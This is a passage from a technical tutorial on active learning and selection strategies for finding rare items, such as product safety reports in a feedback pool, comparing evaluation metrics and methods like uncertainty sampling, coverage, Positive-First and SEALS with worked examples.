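where i is the number of items someone has read when they have found 95% of the relevant ones. If the company found its 238th safety report after reading 10,000 messages, WSS would be 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. A random reading order scores about zero. *Performance of active learning models for screening prioritization in systematic reviews* objects that both recall and WSS depend on where one sets the cutoff, and proposes recording how many items a reader gets through before reaching each relevant one. This also identifies the reports that a strategy always finds late. With 500 labels for 250 reports, though, the company is nowhere near 95%, and the plain count is more useful to it.

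Hit rates are also hard to compare between pools, because a hit rate of 8% is excellent at a prevalence of 0.5% but hardly better than chance at 5%. Enrichment corrects for this, but it cannot exceed the smaller of N/M and N/B. An enrichment of 16 would be close to perfect at a prevalence of 5%, where it can never exceed 20, but not in the feedback pool, where the maximum is 100.

Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha (2024), in *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening*, describe this ceiling in drug discovery, where software picks a few promising molecules from a large library for laboratory tests. They estimate that the software needs an enrichment of around 1,000 to match the results of testing hundreds of thousands of random compounds. A widely used benchmark has only 61 inactive molecules for every active one, so enrichments measured on it cannot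 go much above 61. Rehearsing on a pool where the rare class is ten times too common also lowers the ceiling, so a very good strategy will look much like a fairly good one.

### Forty copies of one complaint

Every measure so far counts each report equally. If the 40 reports are near-copies of a single complaint about an overheating charger, they still score four times as much as ten reports of ten different faults, which would teach the company more.

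Nguyen and Garnett (2022), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, describe the same problem in drug screening, where a search for the highest hit rate tends to return molecules of very similar structure. In their toy problem, the targets lay in the centre and four corners of a square, and a leading search method that maximised the count took far too many from the centre. They give each further find in a group less credit than the one before. A group with m finds earns log(m + 1), and the score is the sum over all groups. Forty reports of one fault then score log 41 = 3.7, while ten reports of ten faults score 10 × log 2 = 6.9. Replacing the logarithm with a square root gives 6.3 and 10. Both formulas give the same ranking, but the size of the gap differs, and the data can't show which formula is right. The raw count is still the correct measure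 of staff workload.

### Class coverage

Another score measures how much of the class's variety a selection covers. Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003) proposed this for search engines in *Beyond Independent Relevance* as subtopic recall, the share of a topic's subtopics that appear in at least one returned document. Assessors listed the subtopics by hand and found 35 for a query about uses of robots, including spot-welding and stock control. Zhai and colleagues concede that how finely to divide a topic is "inevitably vague and subjective".

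Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026), in *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, replace the assessors with a clustering algorithm. They work on finding rare kinds of image, and their example is a search for birds: thirty pictures of birds on similar branches are worth less than thirty that also show birds flying, hunting and nesting. The share of the class found is the same in both cases. Their measure, class coverage, works in four steps:

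1. Take every member of the class in the pool, and have a pretrained network turn each one into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar numbers.
2. Group the members into K clusters with K-means, an algorithm that puts each item with the nearest of K centres and moves the centres until they settle.
3. Check which clusters contain at least one item that the strategy selected.
4. Divide the number of those clusters by K.

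K-means starts from random centres, so Zaher and colleagues average the result over ten clusterings. They set K to 32 because with fewer clusters, most strategies select from nearly all of them and the scores are close together. They didn't set it higher because they wanted at least half of their classes to have enough members to divide into K clusters. When a class has fewer than 32 members, each member counts as its own cluster, so coverage equals selection recall.

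The choice of K, the number of clusters, can change the ranking of selection methods. On one set of photographs, after 250 labels, picking the images the classifier was least sure about covered 85% of 16 clusters, while picking those it rated most likely to belong to the minority class covered 78%. With 64 clusters, the second method led by 76% to 74%. Zaher and colleagues' own selection rule came first at all three values of K they tried, though its lead at 16 was only 0.1 percentage points. It is therefore better to report coverage for more than one K.

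Coverage also needs a reference point, because it rises with k even when a strategy makes no effort to spread its choices. If the 250 safety reports form 32 clusters of about equal size, a random selection of 500 messages covers about 7.5% of the clusters on average. Forty reports drawn at random from the class would cover about 75%, or 24 clusters, so a strategy that finds 40 reports but covers only ten clusters is picking from a narrow part of the class. Coverage also ranks ten reports from ten different clusters (31%) above forty near-copies from one cluster (3%).

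Coverage gives full marks for one report from every cluster, so a selection of 32 can score as well as a selection of 250, and the score only makes sense alongside the count. The clusters may reflect the wording of messages more than the faults they describe. A strategy that spreads its choices using the same numerical representation as the clustering will score well partly because both use the same measure of similarity.

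The first step takes the most work. The clusters have to come from all the members of the class, so somebody must already have labelled the whole pool.

### Rehearsals and live projects

Researchers get round this by simulating the selection on a dataset that is already fully labelled. They hide the labels and reveal each one only when the strategy selects that item. Because they know M, they can compute every measure. In a live project, the company knows N, B and k, so it can compute the minority count, the hit rate and the labels per item found. Selection recall, enrichment, F1, the random mean and WSS all require M. *Prioritising references for systematic reviews with RobotAnalyst* notes that WSS can be computed only after someone has screened the entire collection.

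Putting an estimate of M into the formulas does not help the company much. Suppose a separate pilot of 400 labels has put M between about 30 and 900. The company has found 40 reports, so M is at least 40. Its selection recall is then between 4% and 100%, and its enrichment is between 4 and 100.

Two strategies can be compared on the same pool without knowing M, because it cancels out. If the company gives each strategy 250 labels and they find 24 and 16 reports, the first strategy's hit rate, selection recall and enrichment are all 1.5 times the second's. But if the finds are independent, a gap this large or larger would appear more than a quarter of the time between two equally good strategies.

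Brocidiacono and colleagues offer a way to estimate enrichment without M. By Bayes' theorem, enrichment also equals selection recall divided by the share of the pool selected:

(k/B) / (M/N) = (k/M) / (B/N)

The company knows B/N exactly because it selected 1% of the pool. To estimate selection recall, it could take 50 safety reports that arrived another way, such as by telephone, and count how many its strategy would have picked. If it would have picked eight, selection recall is about 16% and enrichment is about 16 (95% interval 7 to 29). This works only if the strategy applies a fixed rule, such as a score cutoff, and if telephone complaints resemble written ones. They may not, since people describe things differently when they speak.

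Class coverage has no such substitute. The company can have its readers note which fault each report describes and count the distinct faults. This gives the numerator, but not the number of faults the company hasn't seen.

Rehearsals are also easier than real projects, which makes the results look better than they would in practice. The hidden labels are always right, as Lesci and Vlachos acknowledge. Many strategies also need a few known members of the class to start from, and researchers supply these without counting them against the budget. Lesci and Vlachos start with 100 labelled texts, including five from each rare class, and Zaher and colleagues start with one image of the class and five others. In the feedback pool, finding one safety report by random labelling would take about 200 labels, and finding five would take about 1,000, twice the whole budget. Unless the company already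 has some examples, it should count those labels as part of B.

### Repeated runs and what to report

A strategy's result often depends on chance, such as which examples it started from. Lesci and Vlachos describe the missed cluster effect, in which a strategy that starts with examples from one cluster of the rare class can spend its whole budget there and never reach the others. They ran every experiment eight times, varying the model's starting state, the order of the data and the starting examples, and reported the median and interquartile range.

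Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, looked at earlier comparisons of methods for choosing training examples. Of the eight comparisons whose number of runs they could establish, seven had used five or fewer. They then ran one well-established method 100 times on one dataset and drew small groups of runs from the 100, as if each group were a published study. Some groups of three or five put the method below random selection, although its true average was higher. Groups of 50 all came close to the true average.

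Werner and colleagues measured the trained model's accuracy, not the number of rare items found, so their figure of 50 runs is not a rule for counts. Similar arithmetic applies to rare classes, however. Suppose one strategy finds 2.5 reports on average and another finds 3.5, and their counts vary as much as those from random selection. With three runs each, the better strategy will score lower about one time in five. With 50 runs each, it will score lower about one time in 500. If a strategy finds 40 reports, far fewer runs are enough to show that it beats random selection.

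The average can hide large differences between runs. A strategy that finds 80 reports in half of its runs and none in the other half averages 40, the same as one that finds 40 every time. A company runs its selection only once, so it should look at the worst runs as well as the average. Some strategies have no random element. Choosing the 500 messages with the highest classifier scores, for example, gives the same 500 every time. To see how much the results of such a strategy vary, the company has to try it on other pools or on random subsets of the same pool.

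A reader who has k, B, M and N can work out the hit rate, selection recall, enrichment, F1 and the labels per item found, so a report on a selection should give those numbers before any score. A full account would contain:

- the pool size N and the budget B, including any labels spent on a pilot or on starting examples;
- M if it is known, and otherwise its interval and how the company estimated it;
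- k for each run and not only the average, with the starting examples left out of the count;
- the number that a random selection would find, BM/N, and how much that number varies;
- the number of runs, what changed from one run to the next, and the spread of the results.

For the feedback example, you might report a rehearsal like this: "We used N = 50,000 and B = 500, and full labelling gave M = 250. Over 20 runs with different starting examples, the median k was 40, and k ranged from 22 to 51. Random selection has a mean k of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.6."

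## Selecting by uncertainty, spread or disagreement

Many strategies for choosing test items select those a model is unsure about, or those far from the items already chosen, without targeting any particular class, so any rare items they collect are a by-product. To compare these strategies by hand, suppose the pool holds only the ten messages below and the company can label four.

| | Message | Position | Probability | Two dropout passes |
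|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Love the new design | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| B | Delivery took three weeks | 7 | 0.03 | 0.03, 0.03 |
| C | App crashes at login | 8 | 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| D | Battery drains too fast | 10 | 0.35 | 0.30, 0.40 |
| E | Charger stopped working | 11 | 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| F | Plug doesn't fit | 12 | 0.55 | 0.45, 0.65 |
| G | Charger melted | 13 | 0.92 | 0.90, 0.94 |
| H | Lamp gave my son a shock | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04, 0.04 |
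| I | asdfghjk | 20 | 0.20 | 0.05, 0.35 |
| J | qwertyui | 19 | 0.15 | 0.05, 0.25 |

The position stands in for an *embedding*, a list of numbers that class coverage uses to group similar items. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers instead of one. The probability that a message is a safety report comes from a *surrogate*, a second model that predicts the unknown labels and guides the selection. Only the dropout strategy uses the last column.

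Only G and H are safety reports, but the company does not know this yet. The surrogate's training labels included charger complaints but nothing about lamps.

### Random and stratified selection

Uniform random selection gives every message the same chance of being picked. Four random picks find 0.8 safety reports on average, and miss both a third of the time. Random selection uses no model, so it has no model's blind spots, and it is as likely to pick the lamp complaint as the melted charger. But it collects rare items only at the rate they occur.

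Stratified random selection draws from each class separately, in proportion to its size. In the full feedback pool, 500 labels would always include two or three safety reports, whereas a simple random draw sometimes includes none. But Purificato and colleagues point out that stratified selection requires the class shares of the whole pool, which are unknown before labelling. It also requires knowing which messages are safety reports in order to draw from them. The method works on a benchmark, where the labels are already known, and serves there as a reference.

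A company can stratify its sample by something it already has, such as its classifier's output. The 1,000 flagged messages are 2% of the pool, so a proportional sample of 500 takes ten of them and 490 others. On average, the ten contain two safety reports and the 490 contain half a report, for a total of 2.5, the same as in a random sample. Stratifying this way only lowers the chance of finding none, from 8% to about 6%. Taking more than 2% of the sample from the flagged messages would raise the average number of safety reports found, but the company would then have to correct its estimates for the uneven sampling.

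### Uncertainty from a surrogate

The surrogate strategy that Purificato and colleagues test works in rounds:

1. A pretrained model turns every message in the pool into an embedding.
2. The surrogate learns to predict the class from the embeddings of the messages labelled so far. It is either a random forest, which combines the votes of 300 decision trees, or a support vector machine (SVM), which fits a curved boundary between the classes.
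3. The surrogate gives every unlabelled message a probability for each class, and the strategy calculates the entropy of those probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p.
4. People label the messages with the highest entropy, and the next round begins with the larger set of labels.

With two classes, entropy ranges from 0, when the surrogate gives one class all the probability, to 1, when it gives each class 0.5. In the example, E and F have an entropy of 0.99, D has 0.93 and I has 0.72, so those are the four picks, and none is a safety report. The melted charger comes seventh (0.40) because the surrogate gives it a high probability of being a safety report, and the lamp comes eighth (0.24) because its probability is low.

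When the surrogate gives a message a probability of 0.5, the real chance that it is a safety report can be much lower. Suppose the surrogate learned from equal numbers of safety reports and ordinary messages, as may happen when someone has gone looking for examples. In that set, a message at 0.5 is as likely to be a report as not. In the pool, ordinary messages are 199 times as common as reports, so the odds drop from 1:1 to 1:199 and the real chance is 0.5%, no better than a random draw. The real chance would be about 9% if 5% of the training labels had been safety reports, and 50% if the training labels had the same mix as the pool. The number of rare items near the boundary therefore depends heavily on which labels the surrogate learned from.

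Silcock and Löwe tested least confidence on two collections of real text, each with about 1% of its documents in the rare class. With two classes, this method selects the documents with probabilities closest to 0.5, so it ranks them as entropy does. They gave every class equal weight in training. Of 1,000 documents that least confidence selected, 219 belonged to the rare class in a collection of news articles and 69 in a collection of social media comments, where the class was hate speech about religion. A random draw would have found about 9 and 12 respectively. The calculation above would have predicted no gain over random selection. The gain probably arose because few documents scored very close to 0.5 and the batches of 100 reached well into the higher scores.

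Each of these runs started with 50 known members of the rare class, far more than the company could find by random labelling. If it starts with 100 random labels instead, there is a 61% chance that none of them is a safety report. In that case, a random forest trained on those labels would give every message a probability of zero, so every message would have zero entropy and the ranking would be arbitrary. An SVM could not be trained, because it needs at least two classes. If the labels covered several common classes, such as praise, questions and complaints, entropy would be highest for messages that fall between those classes, whether or not they report danger.

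A surrogate can also learn one part of the rare class and miss the rest. *Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning Using a Bayesian Approach* (2020) shows that this can happen because uncertainty sampling treats the model's class estimates as reliable, even in regions with no labels. In one of its examples, the rule finds one boundary between classes and keeps selecting examples along it. It turns to the unexplored side, which is where the lamp complaint would be, only after it has used up the other candidates.

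Silcock and Löwe tested this by drawing all 50 starting examples of hate speech from comments about Muslims. Comments about other religions made up 64% of the hate speech left in the pool but 39% of what least confidence selected. The classifier trained on those labels caught 2% of the hateful comments about other religions in the test set, against 17% for one trained on random labels. *DEUCE* (2025) traces this missed cluster effect to 2006 work on text classification by Schütze and colleagues, who recommended drawing more on knowledge of the subject. The effect did not appear when the news collection's starting examples were all world news and the rare class also included sport. The classifier trained with least confidence still caught 90% of the sports articles, presumably because sport is easy to recognise after a few examples.

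Results on images are also mixed. Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville (2026), in *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift*, found that choosing by entropy typically beat random selection for training a model to mark defects in pictures, even under strong imbalance. Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, found that uncertainty rules did worse than random selection with only about ten labels per class, but better than the alternatives with thousands of labels. Both papers evaluate a selection by the performance of the model trained on it, and neither reports how many rare items were found. But the second result suggests that uncertainty rules could do poorly for the company, whose 500 labels might include only two or three safety reports.

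Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) originally used the surrogate, in *Active Testing*, to predict where the model under test is wrong, and sampled items in proportion to the expected error. If the company's classifier flagged none of the ten messages, the expected error for each message is the surrogate's probability that it is a safety report. The melted charger would then have a 33% chance of selection on the first draw (0.92 out of a total of 2.80), although entropy ranks it seventh. Entropy doesn't take the classifier's answers into account, so it cannot pick out a confident mistake. Kossen and colleagues also recommend retraining the surrogate as labels come in, and using a surrogate of a different type from the tested model so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

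### Repeated passes with dropout

Another way to measure uncertainty is to check whether several models agree. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes the standard form, query by committee, in which researchers train several distinct models and label the items on which the models' predictions differ most. Training a committee takes a lot of compute, but dropout can approximate one with less. Dropout switches off a random part of a neural network, normally only during training. If it stays on afterwards, the same text gives a slightly different result each time the network processes it.

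Purificato and colleagues run each text through the network ten times and score it in one of two ways. The first is mutual information:

score = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Suppose all ten passes give a message a probability of 0.5. The average prediction and each separate prediction all have an entropy of 1, so the score is 0. If five passes give 0.9 and five give 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.47, so the score is 0.53. The first message may be ambiguous, in which case more training labels would not settle it. In the second case the passes disagree, which suggests that the model lacks information. Silcock and Löwe's comparison includes the same rule under the name BALD.

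The two passes in the table give scores of 0.11 for I, 0.06 for J, 0.03 for F, 0.01 for D and below 0.005 for the remaining messages. The four picks therefore include both strings of random letters and, again, no safety report. The lamp complaint scores 0 because both passes agree on the wrong answer.

The second score doesn't use the classes. It takes the standard deviation of each number in the embedding over the ten passes, adds these up and squares the total. A text scores highly if its embedding shifts a lot when parts of the network are switched off. Unusual content may cause this, but so could a rare language or a string of typing errors. A safety report in plain words might have a very stable embedding and so get a low score.

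Both scores come from the pretrained network that produces the embeddings, not from the model under test. Purificato and colleagues do not describe training that network on the classes in question. Without such training, the probabilities in the first score would have little to do with safety reports. Silcock and Löwe applied dropout to a classifier that they had trained on the task, which gives the rule a better chance of working. With the one-sided starting sets, the resulting classifier caught 87% of the sports articles, compared with 56% when the examples to label were chosen at random. But it caught only 9% of the hateful comments about other religions, about half the share caught with random selection.

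### Spreading the choices out

Coverage strategies ignore predictions and try to leave no part of the pool far from a labelled item. The usual version, farthest-point selection, starts from a random item and then repeatedly adds

the item x with the largest value of min d(x, s), taken over all chosen items s

where d is the distance between two embeddings. In words, it finds each candidate's nearest chosen item and picks the candidate for which that distance is greatest.

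Suppose the rule starts with B, at position 7. It picks I second, because I is the farthest away, at 20. H, at 0, is now 7 away from its nearest chosen item and G, at 13, is 6 away, so H is third and G fourth. Coverage finds both safety reports because they happen to lie away from the everyday messages. If the lamp complaint had been at position 9, among the other complaints, the rule would have picked G third and A or D fourth, and missed the lamp complaint.

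Purificato and colleagues describe a version that measures distance only to the last item chosen. It would also pick B, I and H. The farthest message from H is J, at 19, so the fourth pick would be a second string of random letters almost identical to the first, and the melted charger would go unlabelled. In a large pool, this rule would tend to jump between opposite edges and could pick many near-copies at each.

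Both versions favour outliers, which may not belong to the rare class. In *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*, Pelleg and Moore distinguish useful anomalies, which a person decides are worth finding, from statistical outliers. They also note that useless anomalies can form tiny groups, just as useful ones can. In a feedback pool, spam, blank forms and messages in unexpected languages would compete with the safety reports for labels.

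The alternative is to choose typical items. One method, TypiClust, divides the pool into clusters and picks the item in the densest part of each. Another, ProbCover, picks the item with the most neighbours within a fixed distance. Bae and colleagues warned in 2024 that picking from the densest regions can leave out small classes entirely. In their example, 80% of the pool forms one group and 20% another. After a first pick in the middle of the large group, ProbCover picked from that group again. Bae and colleagues' own rule, designed to give no extra credit for covering the same points twice, picked from the small group.

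With 500 picks from 50,000 messages, each pick represents about 100 messages. If all 250 safety reports formed one tight cluster, that cluster would get two or three picks, the same as under random selection. If they were scattered among ordinary complaints, the most typical message in each cluster would nearly always be ordinary. Choosing typical items can therefore spread the labels evenly over the pool, but it can't be expected to find more safety reports than random selection.

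Farthest-point selection did better in the experiments of Bae and colleagues, generally beating random selection on image collections with classes of unequal size but not on balanced ones. ProbCover's accuracy sometimes fell as it received more labels. Silcock and Löwe's results for farthest-point selection depended on the task. Classifiers trained on the examples it chose caught 90% of the sports articles but only 16% of the hateful comments about other religions, about the same as with randomly chosen examples.

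Discriminative active learning, a different kind of spreading, did far better on the hate speech. It trains a small network to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones, then labels the documents that the network most confidently classes as unlabelled. Out of 1,000 documents, it selected 101 examples of hate speech, 94 of them about religions missing from the starting set. The resulting classifier caught 55% of such comments. On the news articles, it selected only 83 members of the rare class, against 219 for least confidence, because most documents unlike the labelled ones were unrelated to that class. Silcock and Löwe have no explanation for why discriminative active learning beat farthest-point selection, which also looks for documents far from the labelled ones.

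They also tried drawing half the candidates from documents that the classifier placed in the rare class and half from the rest. One version of this raised the count on news from 83 to 335 but cut the count on hate speech from 101 to 55. On news, 50–60% of the documents that the classifier placed in the rare class belonged there, but on hate speech only about 10% did, which is too few for the predictions to help the selection much.

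### Disagreement between attention heads

Purificato and colleagues' own strategy, Agreement, uses the *attention weights* inside a language model. A model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attention layer then calculates, for each token, how much weight to give to every token in the text, and these weights add up to 1. Most layers do this several times in parallel, in units known as heads. Agreement works as follows:

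1. A pretrained language model turns each token of the message into a list of numbers.
2. A small separate attention layer with eight heads processes these lists. It is not part of the model under test.
3. For each pair of tokens, the strategy takes the eight weights, one from each head, and calculates their variance.
4. It averages the variances over the message and labels the messages with the highest averages.

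Despite its name, the strategy selects items by disagreement between attention heads. In a committee, disagreement means that models predict different labels for the same item. Attention weights are not label predictions, so eight heads can distribute their attention differently without any uncertainty about the class.

What the variance can measure depends on whether the small layer has been trained, and Purificato and colleagues do not say that they trained it. Their running times suggest that its weights stay fixed during selection. On a set of 25,000 film reviews, Agreement took 5.5 seconds whether it chose 100 reviews or 900, while the surrogate's time rose from 12 seconds to 59 because it has to learn from new labels. The small layer could still have been trained beforehand, but the paper names no task or labels for such training.

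If the layer is untrained, its weights are random numbers. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) gives the formula for a head's attention in that case. The weight that token a gives to token b is

A(a, b) = exp(s(a, b)) / Σ exp(s(a, c)), summed over all tokens c

where s(a, b) is a score that the head calculates from the two tokens using its own random numbers. The paper simplifies its analysis by treating the attention as uniform, so that in a message of n tokens every weight is 1/n. Under that approximation the eight heads agree perfectly and every message scores zero. The real variance comes from departures from uniform attention, and in an untrained layer the heads depart differently only because their random numbers differ.

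The size of the departures also depends on the length of the message. The average weight is 0.1 in a message of ten tokens and 0.025 in one of 40. If the heads typically differ from the average by a fifth of its value, the variance is 0.02² = 0.0004 for the short message and 0.005² = 0.000025 for the long one, so the short message scores 16 times higher. An untrained layer would rank messages partly by brevity, and partly by how large and varied the numbers for their tokens are, since these affect s. Neither is directly connected with safety. Agreement would find many safety reports if they happened to be unusually short ("charger on fire") and almost none if they were unusually long.

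Training might not solve this, because heads in a trained layer often take on different tasks and would differ for that reason. On two text datasets, Agreement selected more minority items than random selection, so its score may reflect something useful. One could easily check what that is by ranking the same texts by length alone and comparing the counts, then repeating Agreement with new random weights to see whether the ranking stays similar.

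### The missing digit

In *Active Surrogate Estimators*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on 2,000 images of handwritten digits, with every seven removed. They tested it on a pool of 60,000 images that contained sevens at their usual rate of about one in ten. The classifier was right on about 86% of the pool. Sevens probably account for most of its mistakes, because it had none to learn from.

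The surrogate also started without sevens, but it learned from the test labels as they arrived. Kossen and colleagues compared random selection with three rules for choosing which images to label:

- BALD, the mutual information score described above, picks the images on which the surrogate's predictions vary most. It ignores the tested classifier.
- Expected loss samples images in proportion to how badly the surrogate predicts the classifier will do on them.
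- XWED, short for expected weighted disagreement, multiplies the terms of the BALD score by the classifier's loss, so it favours images that are both uncertain and likely to matter for the performance estimate.

Over 100 runs, expected loss chose sevens almost exclusively. XWED concentrated on sevens at first, then moved on to other digits once the surrogate could predict the loss on sevens well. The other rules either favoured sevens throughout or never did. When a rule kept favouring sevens, the surrogate stopped improving on the other nine digits. XWED gave the most accurate performance estimates, and BALD improved much more slowly but eventually caught up. For a company that wants to collect as many rare items as possible, though, expected loss would be the better choice, because XWED moves away from the rare class.

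In this experiment, the estimates were no better than those from random selection when the surrogate was never trained on the new labels, as *Active Surrogate Estimators* reports in its appendix.

An unknown class is probably easier to notice among ten digits than when there are only two classes. A seven resembles a one in some ways and a nine in others, so a surrogate trained without sevens is likely to split its probability between them, which produces a high expected loss. With two classes, a surrogate trained only on ordinary messages has just one class to predict. The sevens were also twenty times as common as the safety reports, so a hundred random digits include about ten sevens for the surrogate to learn from, while a hundred random feedback messages usually include no safety report.

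## Selecting items that resemble the rare class

None of the strategies so far is designed to find safety reports. If the company mainly wants to collect reports, it can label messages that resemble the class. It then needs a starting point, which may be a few known reports, a list of keywords, a written description or an existing classifier. Researchers call the lack of one the *cold start* problem. The starting point will influence which reports the company finds later.

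### Finding the first examples

Keywords are a common way to start. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (Wankmüller, 2022) lists 17 social science studies that selected documents using between one and 218 keywords. Keyword lists tend to be incomplete. The paper cites 2017 work by King and colleagues, which found that one person thinks of only a small part of the words people use for a subject, and that two people's lists overlap little. Guessing the wording of safety reports in advance is harder than recognising one on reading it.

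If the company searches for "burn", "smoke", "melt" and "overheat", it will find the charger complaints but miss the lamp that gave a child a shock. Adding "shock" brings in the lamp, but also complaints about shocking prices. Silcock and Löwe point out that nobody can correct this bias directly, because a company that knew which reports its keywords missed would search for those too.

Wankmüller compared keyword lists with other methods on tweets about refugees, posts that insult disabled people and news articles about crude oil. Classifiers trained by active learning on 1,000 labelled documents had F1 scores 0.19 to 0.48 higher than the keyword lists. Automatically adding related terms to the lists usually made them worse. Keywords may work well enough when the subject is a person or organisation with only a few names, but safety problems don't have a fixed vocabulary.

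The company could also type a description into a search engine and read down the results until it finds a report. Rahman, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) simulated this method for building search-engine test sets in *Efficient Test Collection Construction via Active Learning*. The simulated reader stopped after finding at least one relevant and one irrelevant document.

A language model can supply examples when the company has none. *SYNAPSE-G* (Tavakkol, Chen and colleagues, 2025) embeds invented examples of the rare class and labels the real items closest to them. The invented texts serve only as search queries and never enter the test set. In one experiment, where the rare class was comments about transgender people, only 19 of 1,000 invented comments belonged to it. The model had written about the dataset's topics in general, so a prompt aimed at the class would presumably have produced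 more examples of it.

Varied examples cover more of the rare class, but they can lower the hit rate. A message that resembles two known reports is more likely to be a report than a message that resembles one, and fewer messages resemble two examples when the examples are varied. Tavakkol and colleagues show that variety lowers the hit rate when most of the invented examples are valid, but raises it when many of them are wrong.

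They also adjust the number of labels in each round:

labels in the next round = reports wanted / hit rate of the last round

If the company wants ten new reports per round and the last round's hit rate was 8%, it labels 125 messages next. If the hit rate falls to 2%, the next round takes 500 labels, which is the whole budget.

### Ranking candidates by score

With a few labels, the company can train a surrogate that gives every message a *risk score*, f, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a safety report. Zaher and colleagues compare three rules for choosing messages by this score:

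- Most Ambiguous ranks items by 1 − |0.5 − f|, so, like least confidence, it takes whatever lies closest to 0.5 on either side.
- Most Positive ranks items by f, so it takes the likeliest members of the class.
- Positive-First Most Ambiguous ranks items by 1 − |0.5 − f| if f is at least 0.5, and by f otherwise.

Positive-First selects the likely positives (items with f of 0.5 or more) first, starting with those nearest the boundary and moving up to the more certain ones. It selects likely negatives only when no likely positives remain. The table shows the order in which each rule would select nine invented messages for labelling.

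| Message | Safety report? | f | Most Ambiguous | Most Positive | Positive-First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger melted overnight | yes | 0.97 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Charger melted while I slept | yes | 0.95 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Charger got hot and melted | yes | 0.94 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Adapter smells of burning | yes | 0.72 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Plug sparks when I pull it out | yes | 0.58 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Battery gets slightly warm | no | 0.52 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
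| Charger stopped working | no | 0.45 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Plug doesn't fit | no | 0.40 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Lamp gave my son a shock | yes | 0.04 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

With four labels, Most Ambiguous finds one safety report. Most Positive finds four, but three of them describe a melted charger. Positive-First finds three, each about a different fault. None of the three rules selects the message about the lamp. Positive-First and Most Positive differ only when more messages score above 0.5 than the company can label in a round. Otherwise, both select all of those messages and then the highest-scoring ones below 0.5.

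Aggarwal, Popescu and Hudelot (2022) used the idea behind Positive-First earlier, in *Minority Class Oriented Active Learning for Imbalanced Datasets*. They choose among the items that the current model places in a minority class, taking those the model is most certain about, those it is least certain about, or the most varied. They argue that the label is useful either way, because the set gains a rare item if the prediction is right, and the model learns to correct a mistake close to the class if it is wrong.

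Zaher and colleagues tested their rules on three image collections in which a few classes are common and most are rare. The median class makes up 0.56% of CIFAR100-LT, 0.06% of ImageNet-LT and 0.01% of PlantNet300K, a set of plant photographs. Each search started with one image of the class and five others. A simulated user then labelled ten images per round for up to 25 rounds (250 labels), and the researchers trained a linear SVM on the labels. They ran the search from ten starting points per class. The table gives class coverage, the share of the class's clusters that the selection reached, with embeddings from the pretrained network DINOv2.

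| | CIFAR100-LT, 50 labels | CIFAR100-LT, 250 labels | ImageNet-LT, 50 labels | ImageNet-LT, 250 labels | PlantNet300K, 50 labels | PlantNet300K, 250 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Ambiguous | 50% | 90% | 42% | 80% | 28% | 68% |
| Most Positive | 45% | 88% | 40% | 78% | 29% | 63% |
| Positive-First | 56% | 95% | 49% | 84% | 30% | 68% |

Positive-First led clearly on the first two collections and barely on the plants. Its lead shrank when the embeddings came from another pretrained network, CLIP. With CLIP, Positive-First covered 86.1% on ImageNet-LT after 250 labels, against 85.2% for Most Ambiguous, and the two tied on the plants. After 50 labels, Most Positive was slightly ahead on both collections.

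Most Positive did well on small classes but fell behind on large ones, which contain more near-copies for it to collect. Most Ambiguous did better on large classes. Positive-First did reasonably well at every size. The best argument for using it is that a company that doesn't know M cannot tell in advance which of the other two to use.

Zaher and colleagues also report that on CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT, over 80% of the images in a typical Positive-First batch belonged to the target class. That rate can't hold for all 25 rounds in the smaller classes, because 80% of 250 labels is 200 images, and many of the classes contain fewer than that.

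Discriminative active learning did very well on Silcock and Löwe's hate speech data, but on CIFAR100-LT it did no better than random selection. After 250 labels it had covered 10% of the clusters, compared with 11% for random selection and 90% for Most Ambiguous. This is probably because pictures of one kind of object have similar embeddings, so a single example leads to the others. Hateful comments about different religions have less in common, so a strategy has to move away from its starting examples to find them. Safety reports may be more like the hateful comments than the pictures.

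### Searching among the neighbours of known examples

Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, wanted to search pools so large that scoring every item in every round takes too long. Their method, SEALS, works as follows:

1. Start with five known members of the class and 95 other items.
2. Find the nearest neighbours of each labelled item, usually 100 of them. Only these neighbours are candidates for labelling.
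3. Train a classifier on the labels so far, and choose among the candidates with a rule such as Most Positive.
4. Add the neighbours of each newly chosen item to the candidates, and continue up to 2,000 labels.

In a test on 450 ImageNet object classes, each making up 0.11% to 0.20% of a pool of 640,000 images, Most Positive found 74.2% of the class when it considered only 6% of the pool and 74.5% when it considered all of it. The 2,000 labels were 0.31% of the pool, so the enrichment was about 240. OpenImages was harder, with classes making up 0.002% to 0.088% of 6.8 million images. There Most Positive found 35% of the class whether or not it was limited to part of the pool, an enrichment of about 1,200.

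The restriction saves computing time, but the company doesn't need this saving because a computer can score 50,000 messages almost instantly. The restriction doesn't save labels. Choosing at random among the neighbours found less than one percentage point more of the class than choosing at random from the whole pool, so the gain came almost entirely from the ranking rule.

SEALS did best on classes whose members formed one connected group of neighbours. In OpenImages it did much better on "monster truck" and "blackberry" than on "meal" and "electric blue", whose examples are scattered. The company's safety reports are probably scattered too, since reports of a melted charger and a faulty lamp share little wording.

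In a pool of 10 billion images, SEALS found about a hundred times as many positives as random selection. But the Most Positive selection strategy produced a poor classifier on that pool, probably because it kept choosing near-copies.

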